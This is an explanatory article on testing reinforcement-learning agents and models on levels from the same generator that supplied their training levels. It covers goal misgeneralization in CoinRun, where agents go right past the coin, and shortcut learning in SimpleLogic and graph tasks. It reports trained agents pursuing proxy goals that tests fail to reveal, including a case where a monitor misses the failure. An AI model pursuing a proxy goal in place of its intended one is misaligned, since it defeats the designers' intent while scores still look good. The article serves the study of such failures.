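# Training and testing agents on environments from the same generator

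## Generated environments, held-out tests and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The environment may be a video game, a simulated kitchen, or a computer with files and tools. People used to build most of these environments by hand, but many agents now train on environments from a generator, which is a program, language model or learned simulation that can produce new ones in almost any number. Researchers often test the agent on environments from the same generator, so a high score may mean either that the agent has learned the task or that it has learned what that generator tends to produce.

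### Learning from reward

At each step the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment changes and returns a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, today usually a neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Many versions discount later rewards, so that a reward *k* steps ahead counts for γ^*k* of its value, with γ a little below 1. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over chance in the starting position, the environment and the agent's choices.

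The same scheme covers agents built on language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which an action is text or a tool call, an observation might be a web page or the output of some code, and the reward might depend on whether the final answer is correct. In both settings, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the training environments, regardless of why it worked.

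### Generators and levels

An environment generator is any process that produces environments for an agent. A level is one concrete environment drawn from it, such as one maze layout. The oldest kind of generator is a hand-written program that builds a level from a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. CoinRun, a simple platform game that OpenAI released in 2018, works this way. Its program draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. There are 2^32 possible seeds, about 4.3 billion.

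In their survey, Li and colleagues divide newer generators into symbolic and neural ones. In symbolic synthesis, rules or code define the environment, and a language model can write the code. In neural synthesis, a network, typically a world model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, so the environment exists only as the network's predictions.

The curriculum is the sequence or mixture of levels on which an agent trains. An adaptive generator produces levels that depend on how the agent did on earlier ones. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, built an early and very simple adaptive generator with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that rose by 0.01 whenever the agent won an episode and fell by 0.01 whenever it lost.

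### Why researchers turned to generated levels

For years researchers commonly scored an agent on the same levels it had trained on. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues were early critics of this practice. Their 2011 paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, argued that reinforcement learning was particularly vulnerable to "environment overfitting" and proposed evaluating agents on many environments sampled from a distribution. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same group, called for parameterized problem generators that would vary whatever the learner should be able to handle.

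Testing an agent only on the level it trained on can hide how poorly it does on others. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent on a single human-designed level of a Zelda-like game, and it learned a route through that one map. It scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the four other human-designed levels, mostly worse than an agent pressing buttons at random.

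CoinRun made this kind of memorization easy to measure. The character starts at the far left of each level, a coin lies at the far right, and reaching the coin gives the only reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine agents that differed only in how many levels they had to practise on. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth drew a new level for every episode and saw about two million. Each agent then played 10,000 test episodes on levels it had never met, without further training, and the team repeated the whole experiment five times for each of two network designs. The percentages of levels solved included these:

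| Training levels | Smaller network, training / test | Larger network, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

The agents trained on 100 levels had the highest training scores but failed a third of the time on new levels. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap persisted at larger training set sizes. With 1,000 training mazes, the agent solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and a clear gap remained with 16,000. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, compares scoring agents on their training environments to testing on the training set in supervised learning, which researchers in that field would not accept.

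Researchers thus began using generated levels to test for memorization, and the levels work well for this. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately drew training and test levels from the same distribution, so that any gap between the two scores would measure overfitting to the particular training levels. A gap of zero means that the agent can handle the levels the generator usually makes, but it may still not have learned what its designers intended.

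### Proxy goals

Suppose a team trains a robot in simulation to fetch a cup. Each level is a different apartment, with its own rooms, furniture and clutter, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing the cup to the door. The generator puts the cup on a red table in every apartment. After training, the robot succeeds nearly every time in apartments it has never seen.

Two goals fit this behaviour: the intended goal, "fetch the cup", and a proxy goal, "go to the red table and bring back what you find there". A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. If the cup is on a blue table, a robot that follows the proxy goal crosses the apartment without bumping into anything, reaches the red table, closes its gripper on nothing and comes back. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation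 but pursues a proxy goal there. If the robot had instead got stuck against a sofa, that would be a capability failure.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" for behaviour that can be viewed as solving some task well, whether or not the system represents or desires the goal. Its definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent have the abilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the agent act in a goal-directed way while earning little reward. The first, stricter definition fits the cup robot well, since a robot that can cross a room and lift a cup from a red table could presumably learn quickly to lift one from a blue table.

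This can happen even when the reward is correct. In the apartments, the robot got the reward only for delivering the cup. Shah and colleagues show the same thing with a small grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, so its training left out the situations in which shields stop being useful. When they let it play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on full-length episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on full-length episodes.

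The apartment with the blue table is a distinguishing level, meaning one where pursuing the proxy goal can earn clearly less than the best possible return under the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the term formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and measure the shortfall as regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets. With the cup on the blue table, the best return is 1 and the proxy-following robot gets 0, so its regret is 1. With the cup on the red table, its regret is 0, no matter how unusual the rest of the apartment is. Because the robot already gets the best possible return on levels like this, they can neither train the proxy goal away nor reveal it in a test.

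A test drawn from the generator can include a distinguishing level only if the generator's support, the set of levels it can produce with more than zero probability, contains one. If the program always places the cup on the red table, its support contains no distinguishing level for this proxy, and even a million new apartments will not include one. If the program uses another table once in a thousand apartments, its support does contain distinguishing levels, but a test of fifty apartments will probably include none.

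An agent trained on a generator with such a gap can learn either the intended goal or the proxy, since both are equally successful in training. According to Shah and colleagues, which one it learns depends on the model's inductive biases and on accidents such as its random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on simpler features (a large red table is easier to spot than a cup) or brings reward more often.

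### Two meanings of contamination

A test that training has spoiled is usually called contaminated, and the term covers two situations. In the ordinary sense, the learner has already seen the test items. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define contamination as unintended overlap between training and test data. The clearest example is scoring an agent on the levels it trained on, a problem that testing on new levels fixes.

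In the other sense, the test items are new but come from the same process as the training items. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this distributional contamination and summarize it as "new item, old template". Keeping the test set private does not prevent it, because the learner has picked up a pattern that runs through all the items. This is the sense that matters for same-generator tests, which use new levels from the generator that supplied the training levels. These tests share their source with training by design, so the contamination requires no leak or broken rule.

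An experiment with language models suggests how large the effect can be. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on exact and reworded duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. It did not change on a related set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weakened by the model having scored close to chance on those puzzles before the training. Training on other texts that only resembled MuSR items barely changed the MuSR score, so familiarity with the subject matter does not explain the gain.

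Angulo and colleagues list regeneration, making new test items with a published generator, among the remedies for distributional contamination. This may work when the learner knows the template only from a fixed set of old items, but it cannot work when the learner trained on the generator itself, because regeneration then produces more of the training distribution. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic documents for library cataloguing, makes the more cautious claim that new documents protect against direct overlap but leave source bias in place. It also includes unlikely combinations of features, to test whether a method can separate things that usually occur together. A cup on a blue table is this kind of combination.

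### Degrees of separation

Tests differ in how closely they resemble training. The smallest change is a new random seed, which produces another level from the same program with the same settings. Kirk and colleagues note that if a seed is the only control over a generator, researchers can choose only how many levels to train on. If the agent trains on the generator's full range and the test only holds out some seeds, the test guards against memorization and little else. They still want this kind of test to be the standard for all of reinforcement learning, because the older practice did not guard even against memorization.

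A larger step is to keep the generator but change its parameters, if it has any that researchers can set. In *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016), agents trained on 1,000 random mazes and were then tested on 1,000 unseen mazes of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones. A test can also combine familiar parameter values in new ways. Kirk and colleagues imagine an agent that trains with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 would test a new combination of values seen in training, while a friction of 0.2 would be outside the training range. For the cup robot, bigger apartments or heavier cups would make the test harder but wouldn't show whether the robot had learned the proxy goal. Testing for that requires changing the parameter that ties the cup to the table, which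 is impossible if the generator doesn't have one.

A more distant test uses a second generator in the same simulator. For example, another team writes its own program for furnishing apartments, while the physics, the robot and perhaps the reward stay the same. A similar test uses levels designed by people for an existing game engine, as Justesen and colleagues did with agents trained on generated levels. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, their best agent won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of its games on the five human-designed levels. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, the agent did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. The agent failed on the human-designed Frogs levels even though the team had studied such levels before writing the generators, so the two sources were not fully independent. Justesen and colleagues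 described the danger as overfitting "on a higher level", to the distribution of generated levels. The Frogs score alone does not show whether the agent pursued a wrong goal or lacked the skill to win.

Training and test environments are most separate when the test environments were built by other people, with their own code and for their own purposes. These environments provide an outside test, meaning one whose levels come from a process independent of the training generator. A second generator also provides an outside test if its makers did not copy the first.

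How much a test differs from training doesn't determine whether it can expose a proxy goal. An apartment that other people built in another simulator may also have its cup on a red table, in which case the test can't show whether the robot's goal is the cup or the red table. A test from the same generator as the training environments can show this if the generator sometimes puts the cup on a blue table and the test is large enough to include such a case.

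### What else training and test can share

Even when the test levels are new, training and test can share the simulator, the reward code, the success check (the code or model that decides whether the agent completed a task) and any language model used as a judge. Some sharing is necessary. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an agent can plausibly be expected to generalize to a new task only if that task shares physics and mechanics with the training tasks.

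But a fault in a shared part affects both training and testing. If cups in the simulator stick to any gripper that touches them, the robot will learn a careless grasp that also succeeds in every test in that simulator. A shared success check can do more damage, because it can hide a proxy goal even on a distinguishing level. If the check only tests whether the robot went to the red table and returned to the door, it may record a success in every apartment where the cup is on the blue table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but concede that in practice reward functions may go wrong in such corner cases. A designer who never pictured the cup on another table is unlikely to have written a check that accounts for it.

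Li and colleagues find that methods for verifying an environment's correctness are well established, but that methods for measuring its diversity and its fidelity to the real world are under-researched. The apartment generator would pass a correctness check, since every apartment has a cup, a path to it and an accurate reward. It might also pass a diversity check that measured variation in floor plans and sofas but not in the cup's location.

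## CoinRun: new levels that could not reveal the wrong goal

CoinRun has the same kind of gap as the imaginary apartment generator. Its program varies the platforms, pits, monsters and crates from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can earn the reward either by heading for the coin or by going right until the level ends. Cobbe and colleagues modelled the game on platform games such as Sonic and built it to study overfitting, so they did not create the gap to mislead agents. In 2021, another team moved the coin and showed how the gap affected what agents learned.

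### A tie on every level

Let R be the return an agent gets if touching the coin earns the reward, and R′ the return it would get if reaching the right-hand end earned the reward instead. On a standard level the character does both at the same moment, so

R(π, ℓ) = R′(π, ℓ) for every policy π and every level ℓ that the generator can produce.

If the two returns are equal on each level, their averages are equal over any set of levels, whether 500 or all 4.3 billion. The generator cannot produce a level that distinguishes the proxy goal "go right" from the intended goal.

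Testing on more levels makes the score more precise, but it doesn't help show which goal the agent has learned. The best CoinRun agents solved 98.3% of 10,000 new levels. Chance in the choice of levels makes that figure uncertain by about 0.25 percentage points either way, and testing on a million levels would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.025 points. But an agent should score 98.3% whether its goal is to reach the coin or only to go right.

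Examining the agent's failures does not reveal its goal either. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a CoinRun agent that failed on only about 1 in 200 standard levels, and went through some of the failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into it. This failure is evidence about the agent's skill but not about its goal, because the agent died before reaching either the coin or the end of the level.

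The tie came from a design choice, and the same designers chose differently in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant from the same 2018 paper. It scatters several coins at random over the platforms and gives 1 point for each and 9 more for collecting them all. Collecting them sometimes requires retracing steps, so an agent that only went right would leave coins behind. Cobbe and colleagues used the variant to measure overfitting in a game that requires exploration and memory, and did not compare goals.

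Researchers still use the standard game as a same-generator test. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes an attempt to use a network's weights to predict how well it will generalize. One experiment used 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on 20 levels and scored on 500 new ones. The scores are a reasonable measure of how agents cope with new layouts, but if the coin is always at the end, a predictor fitted to them can't learn to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that goes right.

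### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 standard levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The physics, obstacles and reward stayed the same. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed gaps competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident on the way.

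Langosco and colleagues first described the proxy goal as reaching the far right end of the level. The revised version of their paper, published in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this with another test, in which the character could walk through the wall at the end of the level. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the end".

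Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, while the actor moved straight on. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Standard levels could not have revealed this, because the coin, the wall and rightward movement all lead to the same place.

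The agent that Hilton and colleagues had studied made the same mistake, although it had trained for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as long, and part of its network seemed to detect coins. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single time step. When the team that had moved the coin ran this agent on the changed levels, it too went past the coin to the right-hand end unless it happened to bump into the coin. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the agent faced other changes besides the coin's position. Still, a network can contain a coin detector without the agent pursuing coins.

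Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random spot 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested all of them with the coin always at a random spot. They separately counted how often the character died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. The second kind of failure, which is the sign of the proxy goal, became rarer as the share of random placements in training rose. Most of the improvement came at the first step, where random placement 2% of the time cut these failures to roughly a third. Deaths and stuck characters became more common, perhaps because going after a coin demands harder jumps than running past it.

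One level in fifty can outweigh the other forty-nine because both goals do equally well in those forty-nine. Only the levels with a moved coin favour one goal over the other, and here a small number of them had a large effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later looked for such thresholds in mazes, at much smaller proportions of distinguishing levels.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that had memory. They set aside almost 100 million levels for training, a thousand times as many as in the original experiment, and used later ones for evaluation. They averaged results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. When trained with the coin always at the end, their agent also learned to go to the end of the level, and it typically ignored a coin placed in the middle.

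They then widened the range of coin positions instead of mixing in occasional random ones. The program chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the far left, where it had never seen one. So the training levels only needed to separate the coin from the end of the level often enough for the agent to learn which one mattered, without covering every position used in the test.

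Koch and colleagues moved the coin in only a few levels but could put it anywhere, while Shah and colleagues moved it short distances in many levels. Because the two studies also used different algorithms and networks, their results do not show which kind of change works better per level. In both studies, a modest change to the generator achieved what no number of extra standard levels could.

### Coins collected in passing

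Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) showed in *CoinRun* that, once the coin has been moved, the percentage of coins collected is a misleading measure of how far the agent pursues the right goal. They trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Taken alone, that figure would suggest the agent had roughly half learned the intended goal.

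For comparison, they used a baseline that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Many coins evidently lie on or near the path of any character moving right, so an agent can collect them without aiming for them.

With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of levels, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which lets it travel further and pass more coins. When they watched it play to check, they saw it jump up and down against the right-hand wall of one level indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

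To separate the two explanations more cleanly, Shah and colleagues tested their original agent on levels where the coin was present but invisible. It earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. An agent that steers towards coins should do worse when it cannot see them. Unlike a comparison with a random baseline, this one holds the agent's skill at dodging obstacles constant.

Armstrong and colleagues wanted a correct baseline to test their own remedy, a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It let an agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward, then produced two guesses at what the reward had been for: getting the coin or reaching the right. A person could choose between the guesses by looking at one image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on changed levels, using the chosen guess as its reward. A "prudent"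 version pursued the average of both guesses, with no human choice.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE with a human choice | 71.70% |

The best agent scored about a fifth higher than the standard one, but its gain over the baseline, the measure Armstrong and colleagues prefer, was more than four times the standard agent's. That measure is closer to what they wanted to know. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the table does not show how often it died trying to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues also saw it turn back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, which is better evidence about its goal than the percentage. Their scores differ considerably from those Langosco and colleagues published. They report that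 a member of the earlier team confirmed using a different baseline and called the newer scoring method reasonable.

Coins collected by accident also make a proxy goal hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a generator moves the coin in 2% of levels, and a team tests its agent on new levels from that generator. An agent that only goes right still wins the standard levels as often as before. If it also collects 59% of the moved coins by accident, the proxy goal lowers its total score by at most about 0.8 percentage points. When the agent scores around 98%, that loss could easily be mistaken for a few extra collisions with monsters. Scoring the levels with moved coins separately would make the loss much easier to notice.

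Retellings of the CoinRun result tend to leave out the coins the agent collected by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate how an AI can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and reports that the agent ignores the coin and goes to the end regardless. This describes the goal correctly, but it could lead a reader to expect the agent's score to collapse when the coin is moved, which did not happen in the 2023 test.

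### Knowing which feature to move

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level. That is a fair defence of the agent, but the test was still flawed, because the designers had a particular goal in mind and a near-perfect score on new levels could have persuaded them that the agent had learned it.

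CoinRun shows that a same-generator test can completely miss a wrong goal, but not that a team could find a proxy goal it had never thought of, because the experimenters already suspected that the coin's position mattered. Moving the coin, or training on a few levels where it has moved, is easy once someone has that suspicion, but neither experiment shows how to arrive at it.

In a game as small as CoinRun, a careful team might list everything that never changes, such as the starting side, the single coin and the wall beside it, and vary each in turn. Richer settings have too many fixed features to list. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. Few designers in 2018 would have thought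 to test it under pandemic conditions.

It is also unclear how often agents learn proxy goals when researchers aren't trying to produce them. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to cause the problem, so those examples can't show much about how common it is. Two other cases are somewhat better evidence. One is CoinRun, whose designers fixed the coin's position for other reasons. The other is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with an expert bot to follow. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points. This problem, too, was found only because someone thought to test the agent with a bad guide.

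*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a standard CoinRun agent would show uncertainty when it met a coin in an unfamiliar place. The agent could hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain about its next action. This help improved its results on levels with a moved coin, but the agent rarely asked for help when it came upon the coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

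To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the changed levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's images, and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other received only features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. It called the expert less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong a claim about CoinRun agents in general, since Hilton and colleagues found their coin detector in a middle layer of a different network. But for this agent, a monitor that relied on those late features would have had little chance of detecting that the coin had moved.

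Another approach is to predict which goals training is likely to produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. For the main analysis, they put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second. A simple model of how training shifts these preferences also predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

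This is progress on the unknown-proxy problem, because it replaces a single hunch with a systematic search. But the results may depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did. In an earlier maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, following colour over shape. Brown and Young also chose in advance to vary colour and shape. The CoinRun agent's proxy was a direction of movement, which would not have appeared on a list of the coin's visible features.

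## SimpleLogic: two generators for the same set of problems

CoinRun's generator could never produce a level that revealed the wrong goal, because the coin was always at the end. A generator that could produce every possible level would not have that gap, but an experiment from 2022 shows that this alone doesn't make a same-generator test trustworthy. The experimenters trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify short logic puzzles as true or false. BERT took no actions and earned no rewards, so it was not an agent. Two different programs could each generate all of the puzzles, so the experimenters could change how often each kind appeared without changing which puzzles were possible.

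### The puzzles

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. Suppose Alice is kind and tired, anyone kind and tired is quiet, and anyone quiet is sad. The query "Alice is sad" can then be proved true in two steps. Anything that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false. A simple method called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until no new facts appear.

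A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions in each rule. Its reasoning depth, the number of steps needed to settle the query, ranges from 0 to 6. Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of forward chaining. This version solved every puzzle up to depth 10, so any failure by a trained BERT could not be due to the network's size.

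### Two ways to write a puzzle

Drawing puzzles uniformly from the whole set would have been useless, since over 99.99% of them would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The team wrote two samplers instead. The first, Rule-Priority, works forwards:

1. Choose how many adjectives, facts and rules the puzzle will have.
2. Draw the facts and rules at random.
3. Draw a query at random and compute its answer by forward chaining.

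Label-Priority starts from the answers:

1. Draw the adjectives, arrange them in layers, and label each one true or false at random.
2. For each adjective above the first layer, write a rule that derives it from adjectives with the same label in the layer below.
3. Add more random rules, but skip any that would derive a false adjective from true ones alone.
4. State the true adjectives in the first layer as facts, and draw a query, whose answer is already fixed.

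According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle. Forward chaining gives the right answer whichever sampler generated the puzzle.

### The crossed test

From each sampler the team drew 80,000 puzzles at every depth, 560,000 in all, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They trained one BERT on each training set and tested both models on both test sets. The percentages of correct answers, by reasoning depth, were:

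| Training → test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority → Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority → Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority → Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority → Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

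Each model appears to have learned to reason when tested on puzzles from its own generator, but its accuracy drops on puzzles from the other generator. At depth 6, the Rule-Priority model falls from 95.5% to 57.3%, and the Label-Priority model falls from 99.0% to 69.2%. The Label-Priority model does even worse on the other generator's puzzles at depth 2, where it scores barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

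A crossed table like this one is useful because, unlike a single outside test, it can rule out the possibility that the unfamiliar problems were simply harder. Justesen and colleagues' agent lost on human-designed Frogs levels, but those levels might simply have been harder. Here, for each test set, one of the models solves nearly all the problems, so neither set is too hard for BERT to learn. The two sets also have the same mix of depths. The remaining explanation is that each model had adapted to the patterns of one sampler.

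Training on both samplers' puzzles did not fully solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on a mixed test, but this was still a same-generator test, because the training and test puzzles came from the same two samplers. When Zhang and colleagues altered Label-Priority slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, the model scored 98.1% at depth 0 but only 55.2% at depth 6.

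### Counting the rules

One clue that BERT used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers. In Rule-Priority puzzles, 49.9% of the queries were true when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% were true when there were 80. A model could therefore do well on puzzles with many rules by answering "true" without applying the rules. Label-Priority puzzles have the same tendency but in a different pattern, so a shortcut learned from one sampler can give wrong answers on the other.

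To find out how much this clue mattered, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced Rule-Priority set in which half the answers were true at every rule count up to 80. They generated 5.6 million puzzles and threw away nine in ten, keeping the spread of rule counts and the size of the set unchanged. At depth 6 the scores were:

| Training set | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
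|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7 points when the rule count was no longer informative, and the model trained on balanced puzzles did better on all three tests. But the balanced-trained model still scored 26 points lower on Label-Priority puzzles than on the balanced test, so the rule count explains only part of the failure. A network can also combine other clues, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules.

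Filtering out combined clues soon requires generating far more puzzles. If a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature are true, and *p* is above one half, balancing them means discarding true ones until only 2(1 − *p*) of the total remains. The sampler must then produce 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many puzzles. For puzzles with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. For those whose average rule length also falls in a narrow range, the factor is 20, and for those that also have exactly 58 rules, it is almost 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is infeasible.

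### Possible but very rare

Full support fails to help because both training and testing average over the generator's output. If P(x) is the probability that the generator produces puzzle x, and a(x) is the model's chance of solving it, the expected test score is

Σ P(x) · a(x), summed over all puzzles.

Full support guarantees only that every P(x) is above zero. Suppose a model fails on one type of puzzle and solves all others. If that type makes up 1% of one generator's output and 40% of another's, the model scores 99% on the first generator's test and 60% on the second's. Training on the first generator also gives little reward for fixing this failure, since solving the rare type would raise the model's score by only one percentage point.

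An experiment with graphs is a more extreme case. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to identify which points in a 20-point graph are connected. Their generator linked each pair of points with probability 0.08. The models were almost perfect on new graphs from this generator, but they got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups of ten in which every point was linked to every other. The generator can produce both kinds, but two such chains turn up about once in 300 million graphs, and two such groups about once in 10^97.

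The models had learned partly to guess that two points were connected if both had many links. Ye and colleagues traced this to training graphs with paths too long for the network to follow. A two-layer model can follow paths of up to nine links, and on longer ones training rewards only the guess. When the team removed graphs with such paths from training, a standard transformer generalized to the two chains. The models thus learned the general method better from a narrower generator than from one with full support.

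Designing a generator to defeat shortcuts can also work better than filtering an existing one. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained models on three samplers of path-finding problems and tested each model on all three. With a simple random sampler, problems became exponentially rarer as they required looking more steps ahead. The model trained on it did badly on problems that required looking many steps ahead, even at distances it had seen in training. A "balanced" sampler made all distances equally common and prevented heuristics from working. The model trained on it was nearly perfect on all three test sets, although larger graphs remained difficult to learn.

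### Four generators for program examples

Crossed tests of generators are older than SimpleLogic. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that are given a few inputs and outputs of an unknown program on lists of whole numbers and predict which functions it contains. The paper compared four generators of these examples. Two sampled the inputs at random in different ways, and two used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting stated conditions. One of the solver-based generators also forced each new example to exercise the program differently from earlier ones. All four used the same division of programs into training and test sets.

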